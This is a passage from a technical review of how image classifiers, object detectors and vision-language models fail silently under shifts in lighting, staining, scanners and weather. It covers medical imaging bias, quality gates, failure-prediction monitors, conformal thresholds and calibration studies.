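PathoROB is a public benchmark for this problem, with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped to build it, reports that the features of 20 foundation models could be used to identify the hospital a patch came from with 88–98% accuracy. In one silent failure, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

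The benchmark's robustness index looks at the patches whose features are most similar to those of a given patch:

RI = SO/(SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours of the same tissue class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. With 30 of the first and 10 of the second, the index is 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports values from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models. It also reports that combining stain normalisation with batch correction, a statistical adjustment of the features, did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

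Two groups have since obtained larger gains by changing the model instead of the image. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models and raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces a similar method, SPECTRA, which uses a collection of tissue stained in 13 ways and digitised with seven scanners. Given a patch with one combination of stain and scanner, the model must find the matching tissue among 900 patches that all share another combination, so only the tissue can identify the match.

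| Foundation model | Index before | After SPECTRA | After Filiot and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.917 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.918 |

The starting values come from the SPECTRA paper, and those reported by Filiot and colleagues differ by at most 0.011. This agreement between two separate groups makes the gain credible, although SPECTRA's developers used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, which favours their scores. The models also improved on other tests. With stains or scanners not used in SPECTRA's training, they found the same tissue under a different stain in 88–93% of cases, up from 56–83%. But calibration got worse for several models.

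Some individual results were weaker than the averages. On the Dutch lymph-node images, Filiot and colleagues raised the index of an older model, Phikon, from 0.011 to only 0.244, so most of the neighbours that the index counts still had the wrong class and the same hospital. Even a high index doesn't prove that the signature is gone, because the index depends on nearest neighbours. Kömen and colleagues had found that a linear classifier can recover the hospital even when it is harder to identify from neighbours.

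*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours in controlled staining and scanning experiments. Several foundation models performed well despite the variation, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

### X-ray views and missed diagnoses

How an X-ray is taken can also affect a model's diagnosis. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely reporting that a patient is healthy, which can leave an ill patient untreated. Models underdiagnose some groups more than others. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that they can also recognise a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter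 for the finding that technical settings, such as the view, are major contributors to this ability.

Lotter also reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between race groups by using a separate threshold for each X-ray view, according to Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. This is good evidence that accounting for how an image was acquired can make missed diagnoses more equal between groups, but it supports correcting the decision rather than the image. A smaller difference between groups also doesn't by itself mean fewer missed diagnoses overall.

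An invented example shows why setting a separate threshold for each view can be enough. Suppose ill patients score 0.6 in one view and 0.4 in the other, and healthy patients score 0.4 and 0.2. A shared threshold of 0.5 detects every ill patient in the first view and none in the second. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 detect them all without false alarms. The model already ranked ill patients above healthy ones within each view, like the detector that still ranked the person above the bush at half contrast.

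Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar pattern in 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model's AUROC differed significantly between race groups, but at the shared threshold, false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. They did not test a remedy, and a gap in false alarms can have causes other than acquisition. Scanners may create the same problem in pathology. The SPECTRA paper cites a controlled study in which scanning identical slides on different devices shifted the models' calibration but left AUROC largely stable.

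Contrast correction has a weaker record in X-ray images. Sutariya and Petersen trained models on images processed with CLAHE, which did not notably change how well the models diagnosed disease or how well race could be predicted from them. Cropping the images to the lungs worked better. At an outside hospital, it lowered the AUROC for race from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUROC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. Their baseline already excluded side views, so preprocessing might have a larger effect in a system that selects images less carefully.

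A correction that made all views look alike could also discard useful information. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* examined 112,104 chest X-rays and found higher odds of common abnormalities in AP than in PA images, even after adjusting for age and sex. It attributes the difference to both the imaging and the patients. A portable X-ray is a sign that the patient is ill, but a model that relies on it will underrate serious illness in a patient who can stand.

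### Confident wrong answers in medical classification

If a correction leaves some errors in place, a low confidence score could still warn the doctor. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested this under three kinds of shift, using skin images, chest X-rays, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. Corruptions changed the brightness or added blur, distortion or noise. Acquisition shifts used images from another clinic or laboratory batch. Manifestation shifts used disease variants missing from the training data.

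Their main measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is the average error rate as the least confident answers are discarded one by one. If one of four answers is wrong, accuracy is 75% regardless of confidence, but the AURC depends on how the wrong answer ranks. If it has the lowest confidence, the error rates for the one, two, three and four most confident answers are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, which average about 6%. If it has the highest confidence, the rates are 100, 50, 33 and 25%, which average 52%.

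Bungert and colleagues compared nine confidence measures. The table gives the AURC (in per cent, lower is better) for four of them. Dropout runs the network several times with random units switched off and averages the results. ConfidNet adds a network that learns to predict whether the classifier is right, and the method of DeVries and colleagues also learns its confidence score during training.

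| Confidence measure | X-ray, no shift | X-ray, corrupted | X-ray, new source | Cells, no shift | Cells, corrupted | Cells, new batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 |
| The same, with dropout | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 | 12.6 | 56.5 | 31.8 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 | 21.9 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| DeVries and colleagues | 14.7 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 12.9 | 62.3 | 51.4 |

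No measure reliably prevented silent failures. The top-class probability was hard to beat, and dropout improved on it only slightly overall. On X-rays, dropout helped when images were brighter than normal but did harm when they were darker, so a measure that works for one change of light can fail for the opposite change. For skin images, corruptions raised the AURC of the top-class probability only from 0.5 to 0.9, but unfamiliar types of lesion, which correcting the light would not help with, raised it to 49.3.

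Brightness alone could still cause a silent failure. In two examples from Bungert and colleagues, brightening made a malignant lesion look benign, because the skin appeared smoother in one and the lung nodule stood out less from its background in the other. Linear normalisation should reverse a uniform brightening if no pixels have clipped, but they did not test any correction.

Later work suggests that many errors in X-ray classification have little to do with overall contrast. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, measured how much of each image is coarse patterns and how much is fine detail. They grouped images with similar profiles and found that a classifier's AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of diagnoses, sometimes almost twice as much.

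The grouping ignored the overall strength of the patterns. Doubling an image's contrast doubles every value in its profile but leaves the profile's shape unchanged, so linear normalisation would not move the image to a different group. When Halimi and colleagues grouped the images by a distance that depends on strength, the groups differed little more than random ones. Sharpness and noise may therefore matter more than contrast for these errors. The method can sort new images without labels, but a hospital needs labelled images to learn which groups its classifier handles badly.

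## Warning systems and adjusted thresholds

Correction and retraining both leave some objects undetected, and the detector's output doesn't show which images are affected. A team can add a warning system that signals when the detector has probably failed. The simplest is a light meter, while more elaborate systems examine the features inside the detector. A team can also lower the detector's threshold in bad conditions, which reduces silent misses but adds visible false alarms.

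### Light meters and quality gates

A quality gate rejects poor images. A minimal gate for darkness computes the mean pixel value and, if it is below a cut-off, returns "no result" instead of a list of boxes. This lets the user distinguish an unchecked frame from one in which the detector found nothing. Tesla's driver warning is meant to do the same for fog and glare.

The cut-off should be based on measured recall, not on how dark the picture looks. Drone detectors lose much of their recall in the first 1.6 stops of darkening, when a person can still see the scene well.

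Automatic exposure can make mean pixel value an unreliable measure of scene lighting. Most cameras lengthen the exposure or amplify the signal as the light fades, so the mean can stay near its daylight level while blur and noise increase. A warning system can avoid this problem by using a separate light meter, or the exposure time and gain that many cameras record with each frame.

General measures of image quality can be unreliable for detecting degraded images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on COCO photographs with a mixture of artificial noise, blur, weather and compression. From the mildest to the strongest degradation, the AUROC for telling degraded from clean photographs rose from 0.55 to 0.60 for grey-level entropy and from 0.57 to 0.68 for a measure of fine detail. BRISQUE, a standard quality score,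 did better, at 0.75 to 0.83. A gate therefore works best when it measures the specific problem the team expects.

### Photographs refused in Thai clinics

The best-documented quality gate is part of a Google system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 clinics in Thailand. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. A specialist's reading could take up to 10 weeks, while the system could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes.

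The developers designed the system to reject photographs below a set quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics told affected patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing rejected photographs, some of which they believed showed healthy eyes. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* adds that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, so every new attempt held up the queue.

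The refusal rate is measured per image, not per patient. If a clinic photographs both eyes and the system independently rejects one image in five, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of patients have at least one rejected image. The real share would be lower because poor light usually affects both eyes. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a trial in the national screening programme, reports that 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) were referred. This figure combines eye disease, low visual acuity and ungradable images, so it does not show how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph.

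Despite these drawbacks, the gate may still have been justified, because without it the system might have told some patients with damaged retinas that they were healthy. Judging the cut-off requires knowing how often the system would have been wrong about the rejected images, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the researchers had eye specialists review rejected images together with the patient's records, instead of referring the patient automatically. This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work. A refusal is useful only if someone can deal with it, which is also true for a search team whose drone rejects every frame after sunset. Rejecting an image at the point of capture has one advantage over any correction, because a nurse who improves the light and takes another photograph obtains new information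 about the eye.

### Predicting that the detector has missed someone

A gate that measures only picture quality rejects some images the detector could have handled. It also accepts clear images in which the detector misses a person behind a bush. A monitor can instead estimate whether the detector is working.

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania proposed an early version of this idea, the self-aware detection task, in 2023. As Taylor and colleagues summarise it, a self-aware detector can reject a whole image, and the evaluation includes its scores and thresholds. A Faster R-CNN version trained on one set of driving images and tested on another made mostly silent errors. It missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were false.

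*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* trains a monitor on the detector's own mistakes. It compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general vision model that learned from pictures without labels:

1. Run a frozen YOLOv8 detector on training photographs. Label a photograph unsafe if the detector misses at least one person, and safe otherwise.
2. Take the detector's features at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects, and merge them.
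3. Run DINO on the same photograph to get a summary of 768 numbers.
4. Refine the detector's features with the help of this summary, then convert each of the two descriptions into a list of 64 numbers, u and v.
5. Compute their cosine similarity, s = u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
6. Train the conversions so that s is high for safe photographs and low for unsafe ones.
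7. On separate photographs, find the cut-off that wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones, and keep it fixed.

The cut-off was a similarity of 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers have a similarity close to 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125, so meaningless features should fall well below the cut-off and trigger an alarm. This is a sensible default for a safety device, whereas a detector's default is to report nothing.

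The test used 2,693 ordinary COCO photographs with 10,777 people, and six sets of unusual pictures. The table gives the share of people YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. The nearest-neighbour monitor measures only how unfamiliar the detector's features are.

| Test images | No monitor | Nearest-neighbour monitor | Monitor with DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
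| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unusual sets | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the monitor with DINO removed more than half of the misses from the accepted images. Unfamiliarity was almost useless there, which supports the idea that predicting a miss is a separate task from recognising an unusual image. In bad weather the gain shrank to 5 points. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for both ordinary and unfamiliar images, but the average for the unfamiliar sets in its results is 34.2%. Besides weather, those sets contain cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects and tattoos, and none tests low light specifically.

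The monitor raises recall by rejecting images in which the detector missed somebody. It does not find any more people itself, so a human still has to search the rejected images. The paper does not report what share of all images the monitor rejects, so it is unclear how much work is left. Part of the gain may also come from recognising crowds. A detector that finds each person with a probability of 0.9 finds everyone in a picture of two people 81% of the time, but in a picture of ten only 35% of the time. A monitor that only rejected crowded pictures would therefore look quite successful, but it would be of little help in finding one lost hiker.

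### Measuring the distance from clean images

Becker and colleagues' own monitor needs no examples of missed objects. It measures how far an image's features are from those of clean photographs:

1. Degrade clean photographs with random chains of changes, such as blur followed by noise and a shift in colour.
2. Take features from several layers of a detector and let a small added network convert them into one list of numbers of length 1.
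3. Train the added network to give similar lists to different photographs with the same chain of changes, and different lists to photographs with different chains. The lists then describe the damage and largely ignore the scene.
4. Average the lists of clean photographs to get a reference point μ.
5. For a new image with the list z, compute the distance S = 1 − z·μ.
6. Raise an alarm if S exceeds a limit chosen on clean photographs.

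The monitor adds 0.67 milliseconds per image. With a YOLOv10 detector, the monitor's AUROC on the mixture of degradations rose from 0.89 at the mildest level to 0.97 at the strongest, well above BRISQUE's. The detector's own confidence scores achieved an AUROC of at most 0.78. Becker and colleagues point out that these scores depend on the detector having found something.

With the limit set for 5% false alarms on clean photographs, the monitor missed 26% of the mildly degraded images and 9% of the strongly degraded ones. Catching 95% of the mild cases would have meant rejecting 57% of the clean photographs.

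Results broken down by type of damage are less reassuring about lighting. The table gives AUROC at five severity levels. The two contrast rows come from different collections of artificial changes, which define the contrast change and its severity levels differently.

| Change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Fog | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
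| Darkening | 0.489 | 0.494 | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.981 |
| Brightening | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.489 | 0.813 | 0.972 |
| Linear contrast change | 0.482 | 0.600 | 0.512 | 0.844 | 0.569 |
| Contrast, second collection | 0.988 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.995 |

At the first four levels of darkening, the monitor did no better than chance. Some of the darkening it missed was probably harmless, because changes that the monitor detected easily also tended to lower the detector's mAP more (rank correlation 0.85). Photographs taken at real dusk also contain noise, which the monitor detects even at the lowest level. It may therefore respond to the grain in a dark photograph, although Becker and colleagues' tests on real images covered weather and did not include night.

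Training with artificial weather raised the AUROC in real dense fog from 0.77 to 0.82 on one dataset and from 0.91 to 0.97 on another. For light snow, it raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.81. A new camera may also require a new threshold.

Even a 5% false alarm rate can be a heavy burden in use. Suppose one frame in 100 is strongly degraded and the monitor catches 91% of such frames. Among 10,000 frames, it raises 91 justified alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. At 30 frames a second, it would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms per second in perfect conditions. A developer could require several alarms in a row before alerting the user, but neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms would probably also come in runs.

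### Choosing a threshold with a budget for misses

A warning does not change the detector's list of boxes. If the detector still produces a low-confidence box for a person it missed, lowering the confidence threshold would put that person back on the list. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for deciding how low the threshold has to be.

The developer sets a budget α, for example 0.2 if the detector may miss 20% of the objects on average, and collects n labelled calibration images. For image i, the loss L_i(τ) is the share of its objects without a matching box that scores at least τ. If R(τ) is the average of these losses, the method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

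n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term accounts for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With 100 images and a budget of 0.2, the average loss on the calibration images can be at most (0.2 · 101 − 1)/100 = 0.192. If the detector misses 22% at a threshold of 0.30 and 19% at 0.20, the method selects 0.20. With only 10 images, the limit drops to 0.12, so a small calibration set requires a lower threshold.

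The guarantee depends on the images being exchangeable, which means that every order of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. If the new image were labelled too, one could pick the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 images stays within the budget. Each of these images is equally likely to be the new one, so the new image's expected loss would also be within the budget. Because the new image's labels are unknown, the method uses the largest possible loss for that image. The resulting threshold is never higher than the one picked with the labels, and lowering the threshold never increases the misses.

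The guarantee holds on average over many images and possible calibration sets, and does not apply to any particular frame. It also fails when the light changes, because a night image is not a random draw from a collection of daytime images. The formula has no term that would reveal this, so the guarantee fails without warning.

### The price of a night-time threshold

Taylor and colleagues measured what happens when the assumption does not hold. They ran a frozen YOLOv8 detector on DAWN, the set of bad-weather photographs used earlier to test CLAHE, and on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. The maximum allowed miss rate was 20%.

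| Test images | Calibration images | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All weather together | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | The same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | The same night conditions | Within 20% | 43–117 |

With a threshold set on clear days, the miss rate at night exceeded the budget by 8 to 16 percentage points. Separate night thresholds brought it back within budget but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. If the detector correctly finds eight objects in a night image, 16% of its boxes are real with 43 false alarms, and only 6% with 117. A car cannot brake for every box, and checking them all might save an operator little work over searching the whole image.

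The same method can produce few false alarms when the objects are clear. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2025 study that applied it to lung nodules on CT scans with an error limit of 10%. For nodules that at least three readers had marked, the detector found 91% at 2.25 false alarms per scan. For a set with low agreement between readers, it produced 118 false alarms per scan.

The detector missed some objects at any threshold. Even at a score of 0.001, the lowest Taylor and colleagues kept, it had no matching box for 11 to 18% of the objects. Keeping misses to 10% was therefore impossible. Similarly, no threshold gave a usable list in the darkest drone images.

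Separate thresholds also require the system to detect which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone but did not isolate fog. Night is easier to detect because a clock or a light meter can identify it.

Taylor and colleagues propose setting the price directly. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability p of being real, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. It pays to keep the box if

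p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 9, meaning that a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the system keeps every box that has at least a 10% chance of being real. In the study's data, the threshold with the best F1 score corresponded to a λ of about 1.8, but a search team would surely accept more than two false alarms to avoid missing a person. The rule works only if the model's probabilities are right. In fog, 17% of the boxes that the model rated at about 9% were real, so the rule would discard objects it should have kept.

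When Taylor and colleagues assigned costs to errors in this way, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather changed the total cost by only −2% to +3%. This suggests that a new threshold mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. At night, the scores separate real objects from background less well, and changing the threshold does not improve that separation.

### Whether correcting an image hides the warning

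If a team uses both a correction and a monitor, and the monitor checks the corrected image, the correction may remove the signs of trouble that the monitor is meant to detect.

This is certain for linear normalisation N, which cancels a uniform change of light from x to ax + b. Any monitor m then gives

m(N(ax + b)) = m(N(x))

and cannot tell dusk from noon. In this ideal case the loss is harmless, because the detector also receives the same image as at noon and performs equally well. Concealment becomes dangerous when the correction restores the brightness but leaves other damage in place.

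In the earlier example of a person on dark ground, the light falls to one twentieth of its original level and the ground's pixel value drops from 100 to 5. A brightness gate with a cut-off of 50 rejects the image. If the software first multiplies the pixel values by 20, the ground returns to 100 and the gate accepts the image, even though the person is no easier to distinguish from the noise.

A monitor that reacts to noise might still raise the alarm, since brightening an image amplifies its noise. But many enhancement networks also smooth the noise away, which may leave a clean, bright picture that shows neither the person nor any sign that the scene was dark. The smoothing may also trigger the monitor as blur would, so reasoning alone can't settle whether the alarm would be raised.

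A similar conflict exists inside the detector. Training for detection favors features that ignore changes in lighting, but a monitor needs features that respond to them. When Becker and colleagues retrained a detector's features only for monitoring, detection got much worse. Training for both reduced the loss in detection performance but did not eliminate it, so they kept the monitor in a separate branch.

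The monitor can read the original image while the detector reads the corrected one, which takes little extra work and keeps darkness available as a warning cue. In the design of *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, DINO could read the original image and YOLOv8 the corrected one. But a monitor that responds to darkness will raise an alarm on every dark frame, including those that the correction has repaired, so it would be better to train it on the misses that remain after correction. The original image should also be as close to the raw sensor output as possible, because a camera that has already brightened the picture may have hidden the same cue.

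An experiment could measure whether, and how much, correction conceals failures from the monitor. It would use labelled photographs of the same scenes in daylight and at several levels of darkness, with and without added noise. A frozen detector would process them uncorrected, after linear normalisation, after CLAHE and after an enhancement network. One copy of the monitor would receive the original images and another the corrected ones, each with its threshold set for 5% false alarms in daylight. If correction conceals failures, the copy that receives corrected images will raise an alarm on a smaller share of the frames in which the detector missed a person. The gap should be widest where the corrected images look best but recall has not recovered.

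## How far the pattern extends across models and kinds of shift

The seven cases involve different tasks, models and kinds of error, so they are not obviously examples of one problem. The table compares what changed in the image, what the error looked like, whether anything signalled it, and what the remedy revealed.

| Case | What changed | Form of the error | Signal | Remedy tried | What the remedy showed |
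|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drones | Simulated darkness, smoke, dust, glare | Missing boxes | None in the dark, false boxes in glare | Further training on darkened images | Some people were still detectable, but real night images hardly improved |
| Tesla's driving system | Sun glare, fog, dust | Vehicles lost or never detected | A late alert or none | Updated visibility warning, raw sensor data | No public test results |
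| Networks with batch normalisation | Artificial corruptions, including contrast | Wrong class | Distance between stored and new statistics | New statistics | Under a third of the lost accuracy came back, and almost none with mixed corruptions |
| Contrast equalisation | Low light, bad weather | Missing boxes or wrong class | None | CLAHE, learned CLAHE, dehazing | Gains for a classifier, little or none for a detector in low light, some harm to clear images |
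| Enhancement or retraining | Darkness, haze | Missing boxes or wrong class | None | Enhancement networks, training on dark images | Retraining did most of what enhancement did |
| Medical images | Stain, scanner, X-ray view | Wrong diagnosis, often confident | Confidence scores, unreliable | Stain normalisation, fine-tuning | Colours matched, but models still recognised the hospital |
| Warning systems | Darkness, bad weather | Missing boxes | An alarm, weak for pure darkening | Monitors, lower thresholds | Fewer unflagged misses, but more rejected images or false alarms |

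Detectors fail by missing objects, and classifiers fail by naming the wrong class. Researchers and regulators mostly chose these cases because they expected or had already seen a failure, so the table can't show how common silent failure is.

### Three claims that can come apart

Saying that vision models fail silently under shift makes three claims: accuracy falls, confidence doesn't fall enough to match, and the output doesn't show the error. The last two can occur separately. A well-calibrated detector can still miss many people without showing the misses in its output. A classifier that is overconfident in every class can still pass few errors to the user if it answers "too dark to tell" for nearly every dark image.

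Earlier papers addressed all three claims. In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a safety check may fail silently if it relies on a trained vision system and the real images differ from the training data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested the claim about confidence and found that calibration gets worse as the shift grows. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that newer image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were better calibrated than older ones and lost less calibration under shift.

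### How far accuracy falls

Accuracy falls in nearly every published test, but the size of the drop varies widely. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. On multiple-choice questions, the strongest darkening lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The mildest setting of "glass blur", which imitates a view through frosted glass, reduced it by 8.1 points. Turning the picture upside down reduced it by 10.3 points, and the harshest resampling by up to 34.

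The benchmark also includes two common contrast corrections, applied to clear images. Histogram equalisation lowered the score by 3.5 points, more than twice the drop from the strongest darkening. Autocontrast, a linear stretch, did not lower it on average. These results agree with the earlier ones for frozen classifiers, where equalisation often hurt performance on images that did not need it.

*DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on about 9,400 questions about indoor scenes, such as whether a cushion is in view, with the light reduced by 2 to 9 stops. All the models did worse as the images got darker. At 9 stops, a white surface has a stored value of about 15 out of 255, so the whole picture has at most 16 brightness levels. Enhancement networks helped at some levels of darkness and not at others, and never restored the models' accuracy to what it was on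 well-lit images.

DarkQA includes each dark image with and without sensor noise. This is close to the experiment the drone researchers proposed to separate the effects of dimming and noise, although the task is answering questions about indoor scenes instead of finding missing people.

There is therefore good evidence that accuracy tends to fall. Event cameras are a partial exception, since darkness itself had little effect on detectors that used them.

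### Whether confidence keeps up

The broadest recent test of calibration is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025). It used eight tasks with realistic shifts, including wildlife photographs from new places, mammograms from other scanners, and tissue slides with different staining, whereas most earlier studies used artificial corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers, some from scratch and some by fine-tuning foundation models, most of which had been pre-trained on general images.

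They also compared ways of correcting the confidence after training. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides all raw outputs by a constant T. A larger T lowers the confidence but leaves the predicted class unchanged. A developer chooses T using labelled images that resemble the training data, so it may not suit shifted images.

Most surprisingly, the study found that adding unrelated pictures to the images used to choose T improved calibration under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, and these helped even for X-rays and tissue slides. This is plausibly because no class is right for a texture, so the method chooses a larger T, which lowers the model's confidence on every image. That would also explain why calibration on ordinary images often got worse. A developer can't tell whether the trade-off is worthwhile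 without knowing how often the images will shift.

Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever correction was applied. A further test indicated that this was due to pre-training rather than network size. The texture method still improved the fine-tuned models' calibration. Averaging three models improved calibration further, but using the textures as well often made it worse.

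*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two transformers pre-trained on ImageNet. The table shows their results with ordinary training, as percentages. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Model and shift | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, shifted | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, shifted |
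|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 98.5 | 90.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-100 with corruptions | 90.8 | 73.9 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| ViT-Small, tissue from another hospital | 92.3 | 82.4 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Swin-Tiny, tissue from another hospital | 94.2 | 82.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 |

Calibration error rose in every row. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ViT-Small's error rose to 5.5%, far below the 23.5% of a convolutional network trained from scratch. On tissue from another hospital, where both kinds of network were pre-trained, the convolutional network did better, with an error of 12.2%. The advantage of newer models therefore depends on the kind of shift.

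Calibration error rises similarly in detectors. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) studied driving detectors that draw 3D boxes. Corruptions raised the calibration error of their camera-based detector from 8.6% to 13.0%. The best standard correction lowered it to 3.0% on ordinary images but only to 7.4% on corrupted ones.

Their own method also measures how closely the features behind each box resemble those of correct boxes in the training data. It lowered the calibration error on corrupted images only slightly further, to 7.2%. But the similarity measure drifted steadily as they increased an artificial change in brightness, so it could also serve as a warning. None of these calibration errors accounts for missed objects.

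Vision-language models can show an even wider gap between accuracy and confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, reduced the brightness of 100 food photographs to 15% and added noise. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The confidence score it wrote after each answer fell by only 0.03, to 0.87.

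The size of that collapse is uncertain. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), dated one day later, reports 60% accuracy for the same model at the same level of darkness, also on 100 food photographs. Differences in the prompt, answer options or scoring may explain the gap.

### Whether the output conceals the error

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested whether a model's output reveals that it can't see. They added artificial fog to 1,000 COCO photographs and put a red box around one object in each. The share of an object's light that gets through the fog is

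t = e^(−3.912 · z/V)

where z is the distance to the object and V the visibility, both in metres. An object at distance V keeps 2% of its contrast. At 13.8 metres, the typical depth of these scenes, an object keeps 42% at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 3% at 15.6 metres and 0.1% at 7.8 metres. The last of these is less than one brightness level in an image file, so rounding erases the object. The distances are estimates from a depth network, so the visibilities are approximate too.

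Fauzan and Surya asked five small models a four-option question about what the object in the box is and a yes/no question, such as whether it is a car. They also asked a second version of each question with the added option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". The table shows the results at a visibility of 7.8 metres. Guessing gives an accuracy of 25% on the four-option question and 50% on the yes/no question. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer.

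| Model | Four options: accuracy | Confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Yes or no: accuracy | Confidence | Chose "too unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 0.82 | 85% | 55% | 0.99 | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 0.85 | 95% | 54% | 0.99 | 9% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 0.68 | 97% | 54% | 0.89 | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 0.82 | 92% | 51% | 1.00 | 10% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | 0.39 | 100% | 50% | 0.77 | 100% |

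The first four models nearly always chose "too unclear" when the four-option question allowed it, but hardly ever did on the yes/no question about the same images. In the thickest fog, they answered "No" to almost every yes/no question. Half the questions named the wrong object, so this still gives an accuracy of 50%. Like a detector's empty list, "No" hides the failure, because it is also the correct answer when the object is something else.

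Qwen3-VL-2B also declined fewer of the four-option questions when the option read "I don't know" (53%) than when it read "too unclear" (85%). Asking the models to state a low confidence when the image is unclear did not help. SmolVLM2's refusals are weak evidence that it recognizes unclear images, because it also chose "too unclear" for 96% of the clear images in the four-option test. But its confidence on that test fell roughly in step with its accuracy, so it is an exception to the claim about confidence.

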